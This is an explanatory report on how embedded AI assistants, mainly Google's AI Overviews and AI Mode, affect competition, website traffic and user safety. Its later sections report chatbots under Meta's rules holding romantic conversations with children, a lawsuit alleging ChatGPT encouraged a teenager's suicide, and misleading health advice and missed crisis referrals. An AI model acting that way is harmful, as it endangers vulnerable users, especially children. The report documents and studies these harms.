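More competitors normally give users better or cheaper products, but this is not guaranteed. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which each platform picks one AI model from a common pool, and each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best. A platform earns more when it attracts more users and serves them better. User welfare is the average quality users get from their best available platform.

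A small example shows how entry can lower welfare in this model. Suppose there are three equally large groups of users and two models:

| Model | Quality for group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specialised | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

A single platform picks the general model because its average quality is higher. When another platform enters, it picks the specialised model and takes groups 1 and 2 with a slightly better product. The old platform is left with group 3, which earns it 0.80 / 3, or about 0.27. If it also switches to the specialised model, it shares all three groups and earns 0.58 / 2 = 0.29. So both platforms end up with the specialised model, and average quality falls from 0.80 to 0.58. Neither would gain by switching to the general model.

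In Wei and colleagues' analysis, a new platform's entry can reduce welfare, but doesn't always. They prove that it can't if the newcomer picks its best response to the existing platforms and none of those platforms then wants to change its own model. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because the old platform does want to change. In a simulation with five image models, adding platforms improved welfare, though never to the highest possible level.

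The model assumes that people know which assistant suits them best and switch to it at once, but the Bing experiment shows that this is often untrue in search. The model also leaves out prices and gives each platform only one AI model, while real companies can offer several to different users. It also omits how competition affects spending on better AI models, which may be the most important benefit of competition.

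## What AI answers in search do to websites

Websites have long let Google's crawler copy their pages into its search index for free because Google sends them visitors in return. When someone clicks on a result, the site can show them ads, sell them a subscription or persuade them to come back. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that an ad-funded site earns roughly $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views.

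An AI Overview changes this exchange because Google itself answers the question, using information from the pages. Someone who wants to get rid of weeds may read the answer and leave without visiting the gardening site that supplied the information. But the answer also contains links, and a reader might follow one to a site they would otherwise have missed.

Publishers' own traffic figures aren't enough to establish how AI answers in search affect websites. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21% of its staff. But AI Overviews became a default in the US only in May 2024, so they can't explain the earlier part of that fall.

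The same article reports that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 were zero-click, meaning the user did not click through to a website. Many of these would have ended that way without AI, because Google has shown things like the weather and sports scores on its results page for years. To measure the effect of AI Overviews, researchers need to compare similar searches with and without them.

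### Two experiments on Google users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded what they did for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. It left Google unchanged for the first, hid AI Overviews from the second and sent the third to AI Mode for every search. When it hid an AI Overview, it moved the ordinary results up. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

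PPC Land reports these results from the June 2026 revision of the paper:

| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid results per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% |

AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. Ad clicks and the number of searches people made did not change. On searches that did not trigger an AI Overview, the two groups clicked equally often, which suggests that the extension had no other effect on their behaviour.

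The 39.8% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 41% of the total. Averaged over all searches, the loss is about 0.10 clicks per search. People with the ordinary version of Google made 0.53 clicks per search, so they would have made about 0.63 without AI Overviews. By this calculation, websites as a group lost about 16% of their clicks from Google.

Some sites probably lose much more traffic than others. Agarwal and Sen found a large effect for informational searches, which made up 71% of their sample. They found no clear effect when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, though they had fewer of those searches to study. A site that explains how to remove weeds will therefore probably lose more traffic than a shop that sells herbicide.

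The loss also depended on where the AI Overview appeared. More than 87% of AI Overviews were at the very top of the page, and hiding those increased clicks by 88%. Hiding those further down had no measurable effect. Google chooses the position, so this comparison is not randomized, but it suggests that AI Overviews may reduce clicks partly by pushing the links down the page. If so, Google could restore some visits by moving the answer or making its links more prominent.

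Google argues that the remaining clicks are more valuable, because people who still click want to explore a subject in depth. If AI Overviews mainly removed visits from people who would have left at once, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how long people spent on a page, how often they left within ten seconds, or how often they pressed the back button.

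People also rated Google just as highly with AI Overviews as without them, overall and for the quality of information and how easily they found it. A survey after two weeks could miss a small benefit, such as saving a few seconds on each search. But these results don't support Google's claim that AI Overviews lead people to search more, at least over two weeks.

Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,100 people, summarised in *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026). When they removed Google's AI features, the share of searches leading to a click on another website rose by 8.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen's results imply a similar change of about 8 points across all searches, since they found a 19-point difference on 41% of them. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) puts the loss of clicks on searches with an AI Overview at about 40% in both experiments.

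### Few people click on the cited sources

The links inside AI Overviews replace few of the clicks that websites lose. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Pew Research Center's browsing data from March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no AI Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

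Chapekis and colleagues did not control who saw an AI Overview, so differences between the searches could explain part of this gap, though it remained after they accounted for the length and wording of the search and for differences between people. They retrieved the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have changed. Agarwal and Sen similarly found that links inside AI Overviews produced only about 8% of clicks.

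### AI Mode and ChatGPT send even fewer visitors

In Agarwal and Sen's third group, people made 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode, about a third fewer than with ordinary Google. They also rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale. Many participants removed the extension or found a way around AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so satisfaction would probably have been even lower if everyone had stayed.

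Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that Wang and colleagues gave one group only AI Mode for a week. The share of searches that led to another website fell by 18.8 percentage points, and people clicked less on news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. They also trusted the information less, and their use of competing search engines rose by 11.2 points.

Both experiments made people use AI Mode even for searches it is poorly suited to, such as finding their bank's website, so they show what might happen if Google replaced ordinary search with AI Mode. People who choose AI Mode for a long question may like it much better, though websites could still lose visits.

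ChatGPT seems to send people to websites less often than Google does. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) examined browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. About three-quarters of households that used ChatGPT never visited a website from it during those ten months. Sites funded by ads received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

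Many people use ChatGPT for tasks other than search, such as writing an e-mail or fixing code, but it also replaces some searches. Shi and colleagues found that roughly five to seven months after households started using ChatGPT, their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39%. Households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole drop. After OpenAI opened web search to ChatGPT users without an account in February 2025, those users' conventional searches showed no detectable change overall, but fell by 36% in households that had searched little before.

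This makes it harder to say what websites would gain if Google removed AI Overviews, because some users might switch to ChatGPT. If clicks rose from 0.53 to 0.63 per Google search, as the calculation above implies, and each search that moved to ChatGPT produced a sixth as many visits as one on Google, websites would gain visits as long as fewer than about a fifth of searches moved. This is a rough illustration, but it shows why a two-week experiment can't show what would happen over several years.

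### Wikipedia lost visits

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied visits to Wikipedia from search engines after Google launched AI Overviews in the US. They compared visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and did the same with French. Google did not make AI Overviews a default in Germany or France during the study period, December 2023 to December 2024. If interest in a subject rose everywhere, both language versions should have gained visits, so the comparison removes that effect.

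Visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% relative to German ones and by 4.82% relative to French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

This estimate is uncertain. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, but it covered fewer months, and Japanese readers differ more from English ones. Traffic to different language versions had also drifted apart slightly before AI Overviews arrived. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much unrelated drift afterwards would overturn their result. It holds if that drift was at most 40% as large as the biggest earlier drift for German, or 35% for French, which is a narrow margin. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google also disputes their use of referrals to measure the effect.

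### How 40% and 5% can both be right

The Wikipedia study and the experiments measured different things. Agarwal and Sen's 40% is the loss on searches that showed an AI Overview, while the Wikipedia study's 5% is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from people who could not have seen an AI Overview.

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the US, and Google handles about 90% of searches. If 35% of the relevant Google searches showed an AI Overview, and each of those searches produced 40% fewer visits, the expected fall would be:

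0.40 × 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 5.0%

This calculation is illustrative because nobody measured how often searches leading to Wikipedia showed an AI Overview in 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a rate of about 18% for Google searches in general. At that rate, the expected fall based on the experiment would be only 2.6%, which is smaller than Wikipedia's measured loss.

The 18% figure may be too low for Wikipedia, which mostly answers factual questions, because these trigger AI Overviews more often than searches for a shop or a website. The US share also understates how many readers could see AI Overviews later in the study, because Google extended them to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024. If an average of 55% of readers could see them, a trigger rate of about 26% would be enough to produce a 5% fall.

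The formula now likely gives a larger loss, because Google shows AI Overviews in more countries and on many more searches. For a gardening site whose visitors all use Google in countries with AI Overviews, a trigger rate of 70% would imply a loss of 28%.

### Reddit gained comments

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that AI Overviews may have helped Reddit, a site where people hold discussions in separate communities. Google includes sexually explicit communities in its ordinary results but bars them from AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues therefore used data on 105,012 communities to compare the explicit ones with the rest before and after August 2024, when Google expanded AI Overviews to more countries.

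Daily comments in the communities that AI Overviews could cite rose by 12.0%, and the number of commenters by 12.4%, relative to explicit communities. The effect on comments was 2.3 times larger in communities about opinions and personal experience than in those about facts. A plausible reason is that an AI Overview can fully answer what the capital of France is, but someone who wonders what living in Paris is like may want to read the whole discussion.

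After Google introduced AI Mode, the experience-based communities lost most of their advantage. People could ask AI Mode follow-up questions, so they may have had less need to visit Reddit. Wang and colleagues found that people clicked less on Reddit in AI Mode, which is consistent with this explanation.

The study measured comments, which are a poor substitute for visits because most readers never comment. If commenting in the explicit communities fell for an unrelated reason, that would also look like a gain for the others. Reddit also has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and AI Overviews cite it unusually often, so a small discussion site might not benefit in the same way.

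### Google's reply

Google says it sends "billions of clicks to websites every day", according to MediaCat's *Publishers paying the price for Google’s metamorphosis*. This is probably true, but the figure doesn't show whether websites get more or fewer clicks than they would without AI answers.

Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* makes a more relevant claim, that overall traffic to websites is "relatively stable". Google also says that people are moving from some sites to others, particularly towards forums, videos and podcasts. The Reddit study supports this second claim.

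Traffic from Google to websites can stay stable even when clicks per search fall sharply. If AI Overviews reduce clicks per search by 16% while the number of searches grows by 20%, total clicks stay almost the same. Google could then accurately report stable traffic even though publishers would have received more visits without AI Overviews. Outsiders cannot properly test Google's claim without its figures for total clicks, which it does not publish.

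In December 2026 Google started adding clicks from AI features to Search Console, its free tool for website owners. Google said that half of the sites that regularly appear in these features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked several sites and found that most of them did not, but they were not a representative sample. The new reports can't show how many people would have visited a site if Google had not answered their question.

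### The claim that Google ties search listings to AI answers

Many publishers object more to having had no practical way to refuse AI Overviews than to the feature itself. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but most of the options below either reduced their search traffic or did not keep them out of AI Overviews. The table is based on Liu's overview.

| What a website can do | Does it leave AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google Search |
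|---|---|---|
| Block Google's search crawler or ask Google not to index its pages | Yes | Its pages disappear from Search or lose their description |
| Forbid Google to show extracts | Yes | Its listings lose their description, which costs clicks |
| Block Google-Extended, available since September 2023 | No, but it keeps its content out of the training of Gemini | None |
| Use the new setting in Search Console, open to everyone since 31 August 2026 | Yes, and it leaves AI Mode too | None, according to Google |

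In a 2019 Google experiment cited by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a display similar to the second option cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Few sites forbade extracts, and only 0.2% of the listings in Liu's data lacked one.

Madhavi Singh and Fiona Scott Morton argue in a forthcoming law review article that Google was tying search listings to AI Overviews. Websites needed Google Search, and Google listed them normally only if they also supplied material for its AI answers. This tie applies to Google's suppliers instead of its customers.

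Liu describes two ways this could do harm. If Google doesn't have to pay for articles that publishers would otherwise charge for, publishers have less money and less reason to write new ones. Rival AI companies such as OpenAI can't offer publishers comparable search traffic, so they have to pay for material that Google gets for free.

One objection to the claim is that Google builds its links and its AI answers from the same index, and negotiating separately with millions of sites would be expensive. Another is that websites may want the visibility that a citation brings, in which case Google did not need to force them. Publishers have also been wrong about a similar issue before. After Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014, the service's users read about 20% less news overall, according to a study that Zhang and colleagues cite. But Google News mostly sent readers to the articles, while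 an AI Overview often gives them what they were looking for.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Chegg, a study company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025. According to Liu, a US district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed. Press Gazette, which Liu cites, reported that Penske's suit failed because the company had made no formal bargain with Google. This is a serious problem for a tying claim, which normally concerns the conditions of a deal, because most websites have never negotiated a deal with Google.

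Publishers also got little from the government's search case against Google. In September 2025 Judge Mehta declined to give them a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products. He had not heard from any publisher, and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied that evidence, too late for that case but in time for investigations in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India.

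Agarwal and Sen's experiment is good evidence of lost clicks, but it doesn't show that Google broke the law. A company can legally take business from others by offering something people use instead. Agarwal and Sen say they did not study how to define the market or whether Google excluded competitors.

The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google gave publishers any way to keep their articles out of AI Overviews, whether publishers should receive compensation, and how Google uses YouTube videos for AI.

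Britain acted sooner. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without a penalty in search. Google responded with the new Search Console setting, which began working for some British sites on 17 June and opened to all websites worldwide on 31 August.

### Almost nobody left

The new setting let Liu test part of the tying claim. If websites had stayed in AI Overviews because they feared losing search traffic, many should have left once they could do so without losing it. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in Google's ordinary results but no longer appeared as sources in AI Overviews.

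Liu focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked at least one AI crawler, because they seemed the most likely to leave. About 14,600 of them blocked Google-Extended. A second group of 180,000 sites blocked no AI crawlers.

For the first week, Liu used records of each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. A site that left on 1 September would have no citation after that date, but more than 99.5% of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites in these records had a citation dated 6 September or later. The true share that stayed may be higher, because some of the others may have stayed but not yet been cited again.

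A week is a short time for a publisher to make such a decision, so Liu also examined archived results pages for about 129,000 search terms up to mid-November. Each term had two results pages from before 31 August and one from after. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on only one results page in a period, AI Overviews did not cite 62–64% before the change and about 62% after it. Small sites often go uncited by chance, but the uncited share should have risen if many sites had left AI Overviews.

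Liu then compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. This matters because Google also changes how it chooses sources. Here is the share of results pages on which AI Overviews cited a site that ranked in the top ten, with a limit on how much the largest sites count:

| | Before 31 August | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that block Google-Extended | 45.0% | 44.4% | −0.6 |
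| Sites that block no AI crawler | 50.3% | 48.1% | −2.2 |

AI Overviews cited both groups of sites less often, but citations fell less for the sites that had blocked Google-Extended. Liu compared sites on the same results page, adjusting for changes in their ranking, and found that the blocking sites gained 1.1 points relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.33. If many of the blocking sites had left AI Overviews, this difference should have been negative.

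Their citations had already been rising slightly relative to the other group before August. Allowing for that trend reduces the gain to 0.3 points, with a 95% range from −0.86 to 1.46. AI Overviews had cited the Google-Extended blockers on about 43% of pages, so even the bottom of that range would correspond to only about 2% of those blockers leaving.

Without the limit on large sites, the estimate is −2.6 points. Amazon, Reddit and the medical archive PubMed Central account for it. AI Overviews cited Amazon on 60% of its pages before the change and 25% in the first week after it. But citations of eBay and Home Depot, which had not blocked Google-Extended, fell by as much, and Reddit had fully recovered by November. Google probably changed how it selected sources in September, which would explain the drop without any sites leaving.

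Liu also followed 423 large sites that block AI individually. By November, only Reuters had disappeared from AI Overviews, although it still ranked on 108 of the results pages. Reuters has not said whether it used the setting. Penske Media and Chegg had both sued over AI Overviews, but Google still cited them about as often as before.

### How far the test can be trusted

The method did detect the one site whose owner had publicly confirmed opting out. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search rankings, used the setting from 1 to 29 September. In Liu's data, AI Overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of 10 pages before that period and on none of 7 during it. This is a useful check, but one small site isn't enough to show how reliably the method would detect others.

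Blocking an AI crawler is also a weak sign that a site wants to leave AI Overviews. A publisher may refuse to let Google train Gemini on its articles but still want Google to link to them. Almost two-thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended used a ready-made list from the internet company Cloudflare, which takes one click to apply. Liu got a similar result for publishers and news sites that had written the rule themselves. A site could also have withdrawn only one section, which would be harder to notice.

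More sites may leave later. Liu found that only 25–30% of the sites that block Google-Extended today had done so within 90 days of its launch. Among the 423 large sites, the share that had left by November could statistically be as high as 1.3%. If websites adopt the new setting as slowly as they adopted that block, about 5% could eventually leave.

### Why websites stay even if they all lose

A single website can't recover its lost clicks by leaving, because Google can write the answer from other sites. Suppose ten similar gardening sites compete for visits from 1,000 searches about weeds. By Agarwal and Sen's figures, the sites would together get 620 visits without an AI Overview and 370 with one. About 30 of the 370 would come from links in the AI Overview and the rest from ordinary results.

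If Google can still write an answer as long as one site stays, each site faces this choice:

| What the other nine sites do | Visits if this site stays | Visits if this site leaves |
|---|---|---|
| They all stay | 37 | 34 |
| They all leave | 64 | 62 |

Each site does better by staying, whatever the others do. But when they all stay, each gets 37 visits instead of the 62 it would get if they all left. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves the group worse off.

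An individual site can lose more by opting out than in this example. One site that opted out estimated that AI Overviews and AI Mode had provided 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). It may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings while it was opted out, which would offset part of the loss.

Liu suggests other reasons for staying. Some publishers may be waiting to see what happens to those that leave first. Google also pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, according to trade press reports from September 2026. These payments can't explain why thousands of smaller sites stayed.

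Liu's results weaken the claim that the search penalty kept most websites in AI Overviews against their will. But the penalty may still have hurt publishers by limiting what they could charge Google. A publisher that could leave only by giving up search traffic couldn't credibly threaten to leave, so Google had little reason to pay it. Now a publisher with exclusive reporting can threaten to withdraw it, and may get paid without using the setting.

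That threat helps the ten gardening sites much less, since Google can easily replace any one of them. They might do better by negotiating together, if competition law allows it. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could mostly benefit large publishers, and that payment for each citation would not replace the subscribers and regular readers a site gains from visits. More prominent links would address the lost visits directly, but only if people clicked them.

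Google's current setting lets publishers withhold content only for a whole site or section, but the CMA requires Google to offer control over individual pages by March 2027. A newspaper could then keep an exclusive investigation out of AI Overviews and leave its recipes in.

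## Errors and harms when an assistant is switched on for billions

If a newspaper lets Google's AI features use its recipes, the model may give readers the wrong oven temperature even when the recipe is correct. Standalone assistants make such mistakes too, but Google may show a generated answer to people who didn't ask for one, on a page they have trusted for years, while people who open ChatGPT have chosen to ask a chatbot.

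Building assistants into existing products also puts them in front of people nobody would have chosen as early chatbot users, such as children. Children already search with Google and send messages on Instagram, so they encounter the assistant there whether or not it suits them. In office software, the assistant works with private e-mails and documents, which a mistake or an attack can expose.

### A small error rate at a large scale

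The table shows what different error rates would mean if Google showed a billion AI answers a day. The numbers are illustrative. The last column is for someone who sees nine AI Overviews a month.

| Error rate | Wrong answers a day | Wrong answers this person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | About one every nine years |
| 1% | 10 million | About one a year |
| 9% | 90 million | Nearly ten a year |

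If an assistant gave a billion answers a day and 1% were wrong, most people would rarely notice a mistake and would have little reason to start checking. But if only one in 100,000 of those wrong answers led someone to do something harmful, that would happen 100 times a day.

Errors on ordinary websites are more scattered than errors in AI Overviews. If one of ten gardening sites recommends a dangerous mix of chemicals, most readers will see a different site. Many more people will see the mistake if it appears in the AI Overview above all ten, although the Overview's text can vary from one search to the next.

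### How often AI Overviews are wrong

When Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May 2024, its answers included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. The feature also drew criticism for misleading health advice, according to a BMJ blog post. It has changed a great deal since, and several research groups have measured its accuracy.

In the study of trending searches from spring 2026, Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews and used a language model to split them into factual claims. The model then compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the pages that Google cited. Two people checked a sample of 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

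The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. For example, one AI Overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. Because AI Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, 58% of them had at least one unsupported claim, even though the rate per claim was fairly low.

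The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media or YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers read them. But a supported claim can still be false if its source is wrong.

The sites cited in Google's AI Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But most people look mainly at the first few links, and the top three scored slightly higher than the cited sites. The claims in AI Overviews were also no more faithful to their sources when those sources were more credible.

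At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi, which offers tools for building custom AI models, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

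Over the same period, the answers became harder to verify. The share of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In the later test, only 39% of AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the sources backed 67% of individual claims. That 67% is much lower than the 89% in the other study, partly because Oumi checked claims only against the extracts that Google linked to, so a claim could fail even if the rest of the page supported it.

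Google said the test had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection matters more, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so its error rate probably overstates the rate for everyday searches. The mistakes matter less, since Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original.

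*Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) uses the 9% error rate to estimate that Google gives 616 million wrong answers a day, assuming that half of all searches produce an AI Overview. That assumption is close to recent US estimates, but the total is probably much too high because the error rate comes from deliberately difficult questions.

None of these tests shows whether people would have found better answers by reading the links themselves. There is also little evidence that standalone assistants are more accurate than embedded ones. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists rated four assistants' answers about the news. They found a significant problem in 76% of answers from the Gemini app, 37% from Copilot, 36% from ChatGPT and 30% from Perplexity. Many of the problems were missing or misleading sources. The test did not include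 AI Overviews, and all four companies have since released new models.

### Health answers

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. In one, the advice for people with pancreatic cancer was to avoid high-fat food, although such patients often need the calories to withstand treatment. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests but left out that they depend on things like age and sex. Someone with serious liver disease could have concluded that their results were fine and skipped a follow-up appointment.

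Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate, but it still removed AI Overviews for some of the liver searches. The removal affected only specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). People who worded the question slightly differently could still get an AI Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

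A follow-up Guardian article, republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that people saw no disclaimer when health advice first appeared. If they expanded the answer, a disclaimer appeared at the bottom in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this.

A newspaper can find bad answers without showing how common they are. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors had listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers against those lists.

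The AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for most of the lost accuracy points. For 2,065 of the answers, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those answers contained at least one such claim. The AI Overviews did much better in emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. In the other 21 or so, someone might not have got help in time.

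These results probably make AI Overviews look worse than they are on typical health searches. The median question was 31 words long, and the doctors had written their lists for chatbot conversations, which allow longer answers. But Agnoli and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they looked at only the shorter questions.

They also found that links are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. AI Overviews with no sources scored as well as those with sources. The riskiest questions were the most likely to get an answer without sources, at 17.6% compared with 6.4% for the least risky. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview's advice to keep the child awake wasn't on any of the pages it cited.

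The results from the three studies are hard to compare directly:

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending topics, half of them about sport | Difficult factual questions | Detailed health questions |
| Date of the figures below | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Checked claims against | Full cited pages | Extracts from cited pages | Full cited pages |
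| Claims the sources supported | 89% | 67% | About 57% |
| Correctness | Not measured | 91% of answers | 54% of accuracy points |

Xu and colleagues found that sources supported 95% of health claims, but their sample included only 74 health-related AI Overviews. The 57% figure has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%, and covers only statements whose citations the researchers could check. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, since support was lower for complicated ones.

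On HealthBench, AI Overviews scored slightly higher for accuracy than the standalone models in OpenAI's original test, but lower for completeness than the best of them. The comparison favors Google because those models are much older.

Google's ordinary results have long included short extracts from web pages, called featured snippets, which can be wrong too. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that AI Overviews and featured snippets sometimes contradicted each other on searches about babies and pregnancy. When the search was how long baby acne lasts, one answer was weeks or months, and the other was a few days to a couple of weeks. A parent who sees both can at least tell that the answer is uncertain.

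No one knows how many people these answers have harmed. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that when AI advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the effects. A doctor who treats that person may never learn what the patient read. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined other British health charities in asking the government for safety standards and proper monitoring of AI health information.

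### Children who were already using Search

Three-quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 use AI summaries in search results, according to a survey reported in PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that ran the survey, also tested Google's AI features on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes 2,624 tests between May and July 2026.

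Some of the test messages described a crisis or serious symptoms, for which the testers expected a helpline or advice to seek medical care. The table shows how often each feature provided one:

| Subject | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 214 messages per feature | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
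| Substance use | 63% | 77% |

AI Mode probably did better partly because it uses earlier messages in the conversation. It connected a question about a physical symptom with earlier ones about extreme weight loss and urged the tester to get emergency care, while AI Overview treated the symptom as a skin problem. Google therefore already has a safer product than its default, AI Overview. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

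Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference between the answers for the 11-year-old and the 15-year-old. The testers had given Google both ages when they created the accounts, but the answers about alcohol and cannabis never mentioned that the user was underage.

McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, reported Google's reply that the tests used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". Google also said it could not reproduce many of the answers. Because answers vary, this is a fair objection to individual examples, but it is less convincing against percentages based on 214 messages. The tests can't show how often real children write such messages or what happens to the children afterwards.

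Google also said that parents can turn Search off, but a child who needs Search for school can't use it without the AI features. Parents can, however, block the separate Gemini app and leave Search on. Common Sense Media rated Google Search and Meta AI as "unacceptable" risks, ChatGPT and the versions of Gemini for children as "high" risks, and Claude as a "moderate" one. These ratings cover how each product works as well as its answers, so they don't directly compare the models.

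### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that set out for staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour was acceptable. It covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but banned describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

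Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said these passages were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters found out what Meta allowed but not how often children had such conversations. Still, the company had chosen these rules, so they were not an unpredictable model error, and they applied in apps that millions of teenagers used every day.

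Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to these characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta AI.

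The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Meta, Instagram, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI to explain how they test chatbots, make money from them and protect children. The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

Some of the most serious cases have involved standalone chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Long private conversations with a chatbot can be dangerous anywhere, but embedding adds to the risk because many more children can start one without installing anything.

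### Private conversations in a public feed

Meta released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025 with a "Discover" feed, where people could post their conversations with the assistant. By June, reporters had found medical questions, legal problems and home addresses in the feed. Users had to tap two buttons to publish a chat, but many apparently did not realise that strangers would see it.

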